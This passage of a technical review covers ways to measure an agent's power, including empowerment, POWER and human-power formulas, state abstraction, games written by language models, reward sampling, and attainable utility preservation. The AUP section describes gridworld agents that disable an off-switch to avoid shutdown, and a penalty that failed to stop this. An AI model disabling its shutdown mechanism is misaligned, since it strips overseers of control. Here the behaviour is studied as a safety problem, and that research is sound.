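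A worse problem is that embedding similarity can follow wording more closely than meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a deployed check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check flagged a rewrite if its embedding similarity to the original fell below 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into an instruction to administer it, and the similarity was 0.96. The check accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, as well as all 15 faithful ones.

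Frias then compared nine encoder configurations on sentences with the same or the opposite meaning, in close or distant wording. All nine distinguished close from distant wording almost perfectly, but their scores for distinguishing meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two best configurations scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases with equally similar wording, so some embeddings contain much of the necessary information. The test sets had only ten pairs for each combination. Even so, a fixed similarity threshold is likely to merge pairs like "access granted" and "access denied".

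### The paraphrase experiments

An estimator can also use embeddings without sorting texts into groups. Song and colleagues train a contrastive estimator to tell an agent's real futures from randomly matched ones, adjusting the embeddings during training. They tested it on the same paraphrased games as string counting. The instructions for the paraphrases were to vary the vocabulary but keep the facts. For example, "Rod A: [3]" became "Peg A has the third ring".

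The table gives the root-mean-square error, in bits, between the estimates of the states' effective empowerment and direct estimates on the original, uniformly worded states.

| Method | Wording | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive estimator | Uniform | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| Counting strings | Paraphrased | 0.302 | 0.438 |
| Contrastive estimator | Paraphrased | 0.048 | 0.127 |

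Counting strings gave estimates that were too low, as would happen if starting texts rarely repeated. The mean estimate fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits in the grid world and from 0.295 to 0.082 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

Song and colleagues also compared three text encoders on the paraphrased grid world. The smallest, MiniLM-L6-v2, had the lowest error, at 0.034 bits. E5-Base-v2, with five times as many parameters, had an error of 0.045, and E5-Small-v2 had 0.054. The tuning method made a larger difference. E5-Small-v2 had an error of 0.107 bits when frozen and 0.056 with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training collapsed when they retrained the last two layers or the whole encoder. E5-Small-v2 with LoRA had errors between 0.048 and 0.056 across the paper's grid-world experiments, so the gap between the two E5 models may be noise.

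The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to accept. According to the table, paraphrasing reduced the contrastive estimator's error to 0.127 bits. But the paper's appendix gives a mean estimate of 0.025 bits under paraphrase, compared with a correct mean of 0.295. The means differ by 0.27 bits, and a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the difference between the means over the same states. So the two results cannot describe the same estimates with the same weight on each state. Confusing bits with natural units would not explain the discrepancy. Separate training runs might explain it, as might averages that give more weight to frequently visited states.

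According to the appendix, the estimator degrades substantially in the Tower of Hanoi. Its mean there is even further from the correct value than the mean from counting strings. The experiments therefore support robustness to paraphrase in the grid world, but not yet in the Tower of Hanoi. In both games, each observation also includes every relevant fact, which is rare on websites.

### Merging states with the same consequences

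*Bisimulation* replaces similarity of wording with similarity of consequences. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition. Two states s and t can belong to the same group if, for every action a and every group C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

Bisimulation groups two states together only if they give the same immediate reward and the same chance of moving into each group. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where a bisimulation could include the position and dirtiness of the dishes but leave out the wallpaper. On a website, bisimulation could merge confirmation pages that differ only in their order numbers. It could also separate two identical search pages if one page's session had expired.

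*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. A looser rule, which merges states that share an optimal action, may be enough for a single task. But it is unsuitable for measuring power, because two states with the same best action for one goal can differ greatly for another.

An evaluator who uses bisimulation must still decide what matters, because the definition depends on rewards. Without rewards, all states can go into one group, since every action then leads to that group with probability 1. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that learned abstractions can easily collapse in this way. If every string instead has its own random reward, no two strings can merge. The evaluator must first choose the facts that goals may depend on, such as whether an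 order went through or who can read a file. Bisimulation then identifies which other details affect those facts later. It also needs the transition probabilities, which have to be estimated on a live website, so the grouping there is an estimate too.

### Keeping only what the agent can control

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, look for an abstraction that needs no rewards. They study an agent that learns skills to maximise its empowerment, and a model that predicts which skill the agent used from the starting state and a later state. The representation consists of the features this model needs. They prove that, if the policies and the representation keep no unnecessary information, the representation drops every feature that the agent cannot influence and that does not affect what the agent controls. In a web shop, the representation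 would keep the contents of the basket and the stock level, which limits what the agent can buy, but would drop a rotating advertisement.

To test this, they added random noise to the observations in a simulated maze, a simulated robot and an image-based kitchen. The learned representations varied roughly a thousand times more with the relevant features than with the noise. A bisimulation-based method ignored noise that was independent from one moment to the next but picked up noise that persisted over time, apparently because it had learned to predict that noise. Many distractions on websites, such as clocks, are predictable in this way.

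Bastankhah and colleagues also show that starting states and outcomes need different rules. Suppose "order placed" and "order cancelled" are both final pages with nothing more to do. They can count as the same starting state because they offer the same future. But the agent chooses between them, so they should count as different outcomes. In a small environment with such a pair, merging the two outcomes reduced empowerment from 1 bit (0.69 nats) to 0.

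The reverse can happen with a door that is locked or open by chance when the agent arrives. The state of the door does not depend on which skill the agent used, so merging the two outcomes does not change the mutual information. But an agent at the open door has more options, and an evaluator who also treated the two as the same starting state would miss that difference.

A filter based on control can discard other things that matter. Bastankhah and colleagues construct two states, H and K, each with one action that leads to J and another that leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. An agent that maximises empowerment never uses the third action, so the representation can merge H and K. Merging them is harmless for POWER and potential empowerment, since the third action only mixes results that the agent can already choose, but it hides a difference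 in effective empowerment. An agent that chooses at random between the third action and the one that leads to J has 0.61 bits of effective empowerment at H and 0.31 at K.

Goals can also depend on things that the agent cannot affect. The message "please keep this file" does not change what the delete button does, so the filter may drop it, but most people would want the agent to take it into account. A filter that learns from the agent's behaviour may also treat an administrator panel as irrelevant if the agent has never found the password.

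The theory also assumes that the agent sees the full state and collects its own data while maximising empowerment. Transcripts of language model agents usually meet neither condition. Bastankhah and colleagues tested a related method that learns from existing recordings, and it ignored noise only if the recorded actions depended little on that noise. Such a filter could therefore learn to keep advertisements if the recorded agent clicked on them.

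### Testing the choice

In a paraphrase test, the evaluator rewords pages without changing their meaning and checks that the states and power estimates stay the same. A rule that merges all pages into one state would pass, so the evaluator should also make small edits that change the consequences, such as replacing "granted" with "denied", and check that the state changes. Frias's combinations of meaning and wording are a good template. The test pages should come from a different author than the pages used for tuning, because one repair that Frias tried had an accuracy of 0.75 on the data used to fit it but 0.53, close to chance, on separately written data.

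Evaluators can also test an estimate by deliberately splitting and merging states. Adding a random order number to every page should leave the estimate unchanged. Adding the name of the last button pressed is a harder test, because this text carries information about the action even if nothing later depends on it. To merge states, evaluators can remove one variable at a time, such as whether the agent is logged in. If the starting states stay the same, merging outcomes cannot increase the true mutual information, so a clear rise in the estimate indicates an estimation error.

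Finally, the evaluator can repeat the measurement with two or three reasonable state abstractions and compare the rankings. The values will usually differ, but a claim that the administrator page gives an agent more power than the home page should hold under every abstraction. If the administrator page ranks higher only when every distinct string counts as a state, the evaluator may have measured only how much the page's text varies.

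## Computing power in a model of the situation written by a language model

An evaluator can also start from a description of the situation instead of recorded pages. A language model turns the description into a small formal game, and a program calculates power in that game exactly. This avoids trying risky actions on a live website. The language model also makes the state abstraction when it chooses which states to list. But the result is exact only for the game, which may differ from the situation.

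*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) uses a *partially observable stochastic game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several players, each with their own actions and observations. The language model writes the game as a structured list or as a Python program.

Suppose an employee has drafted a request for access to a file, and can submit it or withdraw it. The manager approves half of submitted requests. A suitable game has one player, the employee, and treats the manager's decision as chance. The game has four states: request open, access granted, access refused and request withdrawn. Submitting leads to "access granted" or "access refused" with probability 1/2 each, and withdrawing always leads to "request withdrawn". A program checks that the probabilities add up to 1 and that every action leads to a listed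 state. Another program then computes power.

Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, similarly converted written descriptions into game trees, which standard software can solve for the players' equilibrium strategies. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write the rules as code, which can describe much larger games. They replayed recorded games in the code and returned any errors to the language model for correction. This check can't be done for a situation that exists only as a description, because there are no recordings to replay.

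### Human power as achievable goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a power measure that suits such games. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revised the measure in August 2026 and derived most of the formulas from explicit axioms. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase human power without guessing what people want, but an evaluator can use the formulas just to measure power.

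A goal g is a set of states, for example all the states in which the employee can read the file. The person's capability C to achieve g from state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g
C(s, g) = 0 if s is an end state outside g
C(s, g) = γ × the mean of C(s′, g) over the next state s′, otherwise

So C is a discounted probability of success. If no state can recur, a program can start from the end states and work backwards. Human power combines the capabilities for all goals:

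Human power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 makes reliable options count for more than gambles. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. With this value, a person who can choose between k certain outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, while a person who gets one of k equally likely outcomes at random has −log₂ k bits.

For the employee, let each end state be a goal and let γ be close to 1. The capabilities are 1/2 for "granted", 1/2 for "refused" and 1 for "withdrawn":

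Human power = log₂ (0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.58 bits

Potential empowerment is 1 bit, because the outcome always reveals which action the employee took. Human power is lower because the employee can't choose between approval and refusal. (The 2026 design also requires the starting state to belong to some goal. This would add 1 to the sum but would not change the ranking of one-step situations like those here.)

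Human power can also rank states differently from empowerment. State A from the section on choosing the quantity, with two certain destinations, has 1 bit of human power. State B, with three destinations that the agent reaches 85 per cent of the time, has log₂ (3 × 0.85²) = 1.12 bits with ζ = 2. Human power therefore ranks B above A, as POWER does, while empowerment ranks A first. If ζ were above about 2.5, human power would also rank A first.

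The calculation needs a model of how a person would act for each goal, and this model can include mistakes. In one common model, the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its chance of success). Suppose a page has k buttons that each achieve a different goal with certainty. With β = 2, human power is 0.89 bits for 3 buttons and 1.09 for 6, but only 0.65 for 20, because the person presses the wrong button more often as buttons are added. Empowerment would keep rising, to 4.32 bits for 20 buttons.

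The calculation averages other people's behaviour over the goals they might have. If the manager were a player equally likely to want to grant or refuse access, the employee's chance of approval would still be 1/2. The AI system's own policy also affects every capability, so the evaluator has to specify it. In the 2025 version, people choose as if the AI system will take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they make this assumption to reward the system for making commitments, not because it is realistic. The 2026 version takes the model of human behaviour as a separate input, which is better for measurement.

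To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use

Group power(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × human power of each person)

A higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a group power of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, group power becomes negative however much the other gains. This protects a person's last binary choice, though Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. An assistant that considers only its user's power can harm other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses grid worlds to test whether an assistant trained to empower its user reduces the empowerment of a bystander who is left out of the training objective.

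Under this formula, one person with 1 bit has a group power of 1, but two people with 1 bit each have a group power of 0. A generated game therefore looks better if the language model omits an affected person. Evaluators should compare group power only between games with the same people.

A last formula covers the future:

Long-term power(s) = −log₂ of the mean of [Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × group power after t steps)]^ρ

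The mean is over possible futures, γ here is the AI system's discount factor, η penalises uneven power over time and ρ penalises uncertainty. The 2025 paper's only simulation used a small grid world that the researchers wrote themselves. In all five training runs, a robot that pursued an objective of this kind fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way.

### How faithful the generated games are

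Djaffal and colleagues, who include Heitzig, tested whether language models can write suitable games. Their benchmark has 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments, 9 games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations and 14 scenarios that depend on cultural norms. The toy environments use games written by people to test the scoring method. Five language models wrote the 410 games in the main results, without any repairs, for the other three groups: 135 for the games with known rules, 135 for the open-ended situations and 140 for the cultural scenarios.

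Of the 135 versions of the known games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference version exactly. The structural score ignores names and compares the first three moves. It combines *coverage*, the share of the reference that the generated game reproduces, with *precision*, the share of the generated game that the reference supports. The mean score was 0.366 out of 1, and the median was 0.178.

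| Language model | Games: exact matches (of 27) | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Situations: coverage | Situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

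Djaffal and colleagues conclude that in the known games the language models mostly add structure. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the instructions had ruled out and produced 101 states. But the gap between coverage and precision is large only for Claude. Omission was also a serious problem, since the other four models failed to reproduce 44 to 67 per cent of the reference.

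In the open-ended situations, which are scored differently, four of the five models clearly omitted more than they added. Only 104 of the 135 games passed the mechanical checks. In a comparison of one valid game per situation, all 11 of Claude's games gave at least one player a choice between actions, but only 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 did. In the other ten, every player's empowerment would be exactly 0, whatever situation was described, because no player had a choice.

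A correct game can have a low structural score. Three of the hand-written toy games scored only 0.68 to 0.78, which Djaffal and colleagues attribute to a different level of detail. Agreement varied more between the known games, whose averages ranged from 0.095 to 0.634, than between language models, perhaps because some descriptions allow several reasonable versions. Automated checks of meaning helped little because all 135 versions of the known games passed them. The researchers have designed a review by human annotators but have not yet run it.

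Repeating a prompt often produced a different game. Djaffal and colleagues sent each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting that should minimise randomness, and the structural score still had an average standard deviation of 0.168. In 15 of the 45 pairings of a language model with a game, all three attempts had the same structure. That structure matched the reference in only 4 of the 15 pairings and differed from it in the other 11.

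For the cultural scenarios, the researchers compared prompts that named the country with prompts that left it out. Naming it lowered the structural score for four of the five language models, by as much as 0.144 (for Qwen), while the automated scores for meaning fell by at most 0.019. In one scenario, a robot handles an anonymous complaint about a manager that came with no evidence. When the prompt placed the scenario in India, Llama wrote 8 states and let the robot go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When the label was "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states.

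This evidence for a country effect is weak, because each model attempted each prompt only once, at a setting that allows more randomness. Qwen's results also varied the most between identical prompts in the known games, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If they varied as much in the cultural games, a drop of 0.144 over 14 scenarios would be about one standard error. According to a note on the results, DeepSeek's figures without the country are estimates based on the other models, so its small drop adds no independent evidence.

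Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how much any of these differences affects empowerment in their scenarios. They point out that empowerment depends on the generated game, so a change in the game's outcomes can change the empowerment value.

### How one error changes the result

The employee's four-state game shows how large the effect can be. The table compares the correct game with three versions that each contain one error. The goals are the end states listed in each version, and POWER uses independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1.

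| Version of the game | Potential empowerment | Human power | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.65 |
| Adds an "override" action that always grants access | 1.17 bits | 1.17 bits | 0.70 |
| Omits refusal, so submitting always succeeds | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Omits withdrawal, so the employee can only submit | 0 bits | −1 bit | 0.50 |

All four versions pass the mechanical checks. The invented override doubles human power. Omitting refusal leaves empowerment unchanged but raises human power, because approval now looks certain. Omissions can raise or lower the result, so an evaluator can't correct for them by assuming that a missing outcome makes the estimate of power too low.

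The structural score is a poor guide to the effects of these errors. An extra button that does the same as "submit" makes the game less like the reference, but it changes none of the three values if the employee chooses perfectly. The override is also a single extra action, but it has a large effect because it makes something new possible. POWER and potential empowerment assume the best use of every action, so they include the full benefit of an invented one. Heitzig and Potham warn similarly that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead an AI system into wishful thinking.

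### Checking a generated game

The check should begin before the language model writes anything. A reviewer reads the description and lists the people affected, what each can do and how the situation can end. If a rule is missing, the evaluator should add it to the description. Aguilar Martín (2026) found in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* that language models correctly coded the rules they received but did not work out a missing rule from examples, even with more examples.

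The evaluator then generates several games, using different language models, repeated attempts and reworded descriptions, including one that omits the country if the country should not matter. Similarly, a psychology study by Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had a language model write ten separate probabilistic models of each of a set of sports stories. The pooled predictions resembled people's judgments about as closely as one group's judgments resembled another's. This supports using several versions to represent different readings of a text, though it does not show that any of them is correct.

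The evaluator should calculate power in every game that passes the mechanical checks and report the range. For the four versions of the employee's game, human power ranges from −1 to 1.17 bits. The average, 0.44, would hide that the employee has a choice in some versions and none in others. The correct value can still fall outside the range, as the 11 consistent mismatches suggest. To compare two situations, it is better to calculate the difference in power within each game and report the range of differences. If one language model splits every outcome into two that the person can freely choose between, both situations gain 1 bit and the difference stays the same.

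The reviewer should then compare the actions and end states with their list from the start, beginning with the games that gave the highest and lowest values. Deleting one action at a time and recalculating shows which actions affect the result most. For example, deleting the override cuts human power from 1.17 to 0.58 bits, so the reviewer should check where the description mentions it. This test finds actions the language model invented, but the reviewer still needs the list to find anything the model left out.

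A second language model cannot adequately replace the human reviewer. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked language models to translate English logic problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, 87 to 99 per cent of the outputs compiled. But one translation turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the language model acting as judge missed the error.

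If the real system is available, the evaluator can also test the game against it, but random tests may miss the rules that matter most. In one of Aguilar Martín's board games, a tiebreak rule decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. At 2.5 per cent, 20 random games have a 60 per cent chance of missing the rule, and 100 have an 8 per cent chance. A version without the rule passed every random test, but the program that planned with it won 40 per cent of its games, compared with 50 per cent for a correct version. In another game, Aguilar Martín exposed an error by replacing one of 2,000 random games with one that a trusted planner had played. For a power estimate, the evaluator should likewise try the actions that change the result most, if it is safe.

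## Sampling random rewards to estimate average optimal value

A program can solve a generated game exactly only if the game is small. For a larger game, or a website that the evaluator can reset to the same starting point, the evaluator has to estimate POWER by sampling. The evaluator draws a reward function at random and gives it to a *planner*, a program that searches for or learns a good policy. The evaluator then runs that policy from the state of interest and adds up the discounted rewards, leaving out the first and rescaling the sum as in the definition of POWER. This gives one sample, and the estimate is the average over many reward functions. Gladstone AI's open-source tool POWERplay estimates POWER in formal worlds, including some with several agents.

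### How many draws are enough

At L, the page with three working links, each sample is the largest of three uniform draws. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(3/80) = 0.194. The standard error of an average of n samples is 0.194/√n, or about 0.019 for 100 samples. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about 1,500 samples.

The number of samples needed for a given precision does not grow with the number of states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does every sample, and the standard error from n samples is at most 0.5/√n. The rewards don't have to be listed in advance either, since a program can generate each one when the planner first uses it. The hard part in a large world is finding a good policy for each reward function.

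Most questions about power compare two states, and the evaluator should use the same sampled reward functions for both. Suppose one of L's three links breaks, so that POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.667, a difference of 0.083. If the evaluator draws reward functions separately for the intact and broken pages, the standard error of the difference is 0.031 with 100 draws per page. With only ten draws per page, the broken page gets the higher estimate about one time in five. Sharing the draws reduces the standard error for 100 draws to 0.016, and the broken page can never get the higher estimate, because everything reachable from it is also reachable from the intact page. Separate draws would need about 3.5 times as many samples for the same precision. Sharing makes no difference when comparing L and R if they have no final pages in common, because the rewards on those pages are independent anyway.

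### Which rewards to draw

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) compares several distributions of random rewards. The paper aims to train an agent that can act on any new reward function immediately, so it trains the agent to maximize its average return over random reward functions. This average is close to what an evaluator of POWER wants to estimate, so the evaluator faces the same choices of reward distribution.

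The most neutral distribution is *white noise*, where each state's reward is independent of the others. A *Dirichlet prior* makes rewards smoother by favouring similar rewards for consecutive states in recorded data. *Random goal-reaching* rewards only one randomly chosen state. *Scattered* rewards use several such goals with random weights, and with suitable scaling they approach white noise as the number of goals grows.

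The choice can change which page has more power. The table compares three pages that each lead to a few final pages. In the "smooth" column, similar final pages always have the same reward, an extreme form of smoothness. In the last column, the goal is one of 100 possible final pages.

| Page | Independent uniform rewards | Smooth rewards | One random goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three links to unrelated pages | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
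| Three links to one shirt in three shades of blue | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Two links to unrelated pages | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The shirt page has higher POWER than the page with two unrelated links unless rewards are smooth. The reward distribution also affects how much extra options are worth. With independent rewards, going from 10 links to 20 raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.95, because the best of ten pages usually already has a high reward. With a single random goal, the same change doubles POWER. A single random goal is a reasonable model of someone who needs one particular document, while independent rewards better fit someone who would be happy with any of several restaurants.

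Single goals are also harder to sample. If there are 1,000 possible goals, 100 draws have a 74 per cent chance of missing all three of L's pages, which would make the estimate 0.

Smoothness over time seems risky for websites. The Dirichlet prior favors similar rewards for pages one click apart, which may well suit two product pages but not a page showing a file and the "file deleted" message that follows it. An evaluator who wants smooth rewards could instead make them depend on the listed facts about the state, such as whether the file exists.

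In Ollivier's definitions, white noise is scaled so that states that appear less often in the recorded data get larger rewards, typically ten times as large for a state that appears a hundredth as often as another. This scaling lets the mathematics carry over to continuous worlds, but an administrator panel could then have high POWER partly because the recorded agents rarely opened it. With a finite list of states, independent rewards with equal variance avoid this problem.

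Ollivier argues that a mixture of these distributions has the best chance of covering unknown future tasks. That is reasonable for training an agent, but for measuring power it seems better to report each distribution separately, because a single average would hide a reversal like the one in the table.

### What the discount factor changes

Suppose a login page has only one link, which leads to a page like L. The agent collects an average reward of 1/2 at that page and then gets the best of three draws, so POWER at the login page is 0.5 + 0.25γ. A page with two final destinations has POWER 0.667 at any γ. The login page has less POWER than that at γ = 0.5 (0.625) but more at γ = 0.9 (0.725).

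High discount factors make nearby pages hard to tell apart. Turner and colleagues prove in their paper on POWER that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a home page and a help page that link to each other can differ by at most 0.01, about half the standard error from 100 draws at L. The evaluator can also use this bound to check the planner. If the estimates for two such pages differ by 0.1 and the sampling error is small, the planner must be doing worse from one page than from the other.

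The runs also have to be long enough. With γ = 0.99, the first 30 steps account for only 26 per cent of the total weight in POWER, so an evaluator who stops every run after 30 steps has in effect chosen a shorter horizon and should report this.

### How the planner biases the estimate

POWER is defined using the best policy for each reward function, but the evaluator only has the policies the planner finds. In the earlier example from Turner and colleagues, two of the five final states are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards, POWER at the starting state is 5/6, or 0.83. An agent that knows nothing about the world and acts at random gets 0.50, and one that knows how to reach only the three easy final states gets 0.75. The estimate therefore rises as the agent learns, even though the world stays the same.

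Missed options reversed the ranking of two states in that world, and this can happen even when the planner is not very weak. Suppose the planner finds the best of L's three links with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Its average result is 0.375 + 0.375q. If q is below 0.78, L scores lower than a page with two links where the planner always finds the better one. The estimate then depends on both the planner and the state, which is misleading if we want to measure the state alone.

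Training one planner for all reward functions saves time but adds a similar bias. Ollivier considers agents that compress each reward function into a short list of numbers, so reward functions with the same compressed version share one policy. The best shared policy is optimal for the average of those reward functions. Suppose that at L the compressed version keeps only the reward of the first page. The best policy is then to choose the first page if its reward is above 1/2 and either of the others otherwise. This earns 0.625 on average, compared with 0.75 for an agent that knows all three rewards.

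The estimate can also be too high. At N, where every link leads to one of eight random pages, POWER is 0.5. Suppose the planner tries each of the three links once and picks the one with the best result, and the evaluator records that result as the sample. The samples then average 0.72, because each is the best of three random results. Choosing the policy using one set of runs and scoring it on new ones avoids this bias. At N, the new runs average 0.5, the correct value.

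If the planner's choices are scored on new runs, the expected estimate can't exceed the true POWER, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. An evaluator can give the planner more time, or try a stronger one, and see whether the estimate keeps rising. If it stops rising, that is some reassurance that the estimate is close to the true value, though both planners may have missed the same option. When comparing two states, the evaluator should check the planner at both, because the difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily a lower bound on the difference in POWER.

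### Attainable utility preservation

The main practical use of random rewards has been to make agents cautious. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) for agents whose designers may have left something out of the reward function. A robot rewarded only for reaching the other side of a room might break a vase on the way. Listing every kind of damage in advance is impractical, but many kinds affect the robot's ability to pursue other goals. AUP therefore penalises changes in how well the agent could do on a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, which need not include the goal the designers intended.

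For each auxiliary reward function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best discounted return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The method then divides the penalty by the sum of the values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by λ, and subtracts it from the agent's reward for its task. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

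AUP can penalise an action even when it leaves POWER unchanged. Suppose doing nothing leads to one dead end and acting leads to another, each with its own random reward. POWER is 1/2 either way, but the two rewards differ by 1/3 on average, and AUP penalises that difference. Taking the absolute value stops gains for some goals from cancelling losses for others, and it also makes the agent avoid gaining power. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to avoid such gains because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

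They tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one thing for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. By default, they used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the values over 6,000 episodes. A version of AUP that used those values to plan nine steps ahead had the best outcome in all five gridworlds, while an ordinary learning agent did so in only two. Five auxiliary reward functions were enough in the crate gridworld.

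In the off-switch test, the agent was shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. A version of AUP that compared only single actions failed this test. After waiting one step, the agent could still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly changed the best achievable values. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch was only 1. If the penalty had been measured against being shut down, it would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. An evaluator who compares POWER just before and after each action can similarly miss a change that takes several steps, and should also compare the start of the sequence with its end.

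### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

These gridworlds have only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of living and dead cells evolve by simple rules. They said that AUP needed further research before it could work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then adapted AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which don't affect its task reward.

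The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward, used in place of a random number for every state, which would have been far too hard to learn from. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from different situations, and the final 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty.

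The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

In a separate set of runs on the easy version, the same settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28 per cent. Turner and colleagues note that the results seem sensitive to which environments the program generates. They mostly tested agents on the environments used for training, but AUP also reduced side effects when every episode took place in a new environment.

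One auxiliary reward might be enough because, as Turner and colleagues suspect, the best achievable values for different reward functions rise and fall together, so destroying a pattern is bad for most goals. If a page links to 20 final pages and an action cuts the agent off from all but one of them, a single random reward function has a 95 per cent chance of showing a loss, because its best page is probably among the 19 that are gone. If the action removes only one page, the chance is 5 per cent, and even 30 reward functions would miss the loss about one time in five. A few random rewards can detect broad damage but can easily miss the loss of one important option, such as the ability to restore a backup.

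The good behaviour in SafeLife does not show that the agent estimated average optimal value well. One reward function gives little information about an average over many, and nobody compared the learned values with the true optimal ones. More auxiliary rewards should have improved the estimate, but the agent did worse with four or eight than with one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not find the reason. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task, for reasons unrelated to side effects. An agent trained with a simpler penalty on every changed cell, which requires no value estimates, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the four tasks. However, it did badly on task reward and usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random.

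Some evidence suggests that the choice of auxiliary reward matters. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned auxiliary reward with a random combination of what was on the screen, the penalty did little in three tasks. In the fourth, it removed 48 per cent of side effects and matched AUP on reward, although the paper elsewhere describes its performance on that task as extremely poor.

Later work has done more to justify caution than to improve the estimates. Turner's 2022 thesis describes avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI system its real objective only after a delay. Until then, the system does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This justifies averaging over goals that people might plausibly have, but not over arbitrary rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the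 AUP penalty to language model agents but replaces the optimal values with arbitrary scores, so the penalty no longer estimates what the agent could achieve.

### Written goals for language model agents

For a language model agent, a written goal can replace a reward function. On a website, for example, the goal "Cancel the second order" gives a reward of 1 if the order ends up cancelled and 0 otherwise. For each goal drawn from a list, the evaluator resets the website to the state of interest, gives the agent the goal and checks the result with a program. The average success rate is the estimate of average optimal value. Unlike POWER, it doesn't depend on how soon the agent succeeds, unless the evaluator discounts later successes.

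Testing both states on the same goals helps here too. Suppose there are 200 goals, the agent achieves 60 per cent of them from an ordinary account, and administrator rights make another 10 achievable. The true difference in success rate is then 0.05. If each account is tested on a different random set of goals, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.048, almost as large as the difference itself. With the same goals and an agent that behaves consistently, it is 0.015. Real agents sometimes fail at goals they achieved before, so the reduction in error will usually be smaller.

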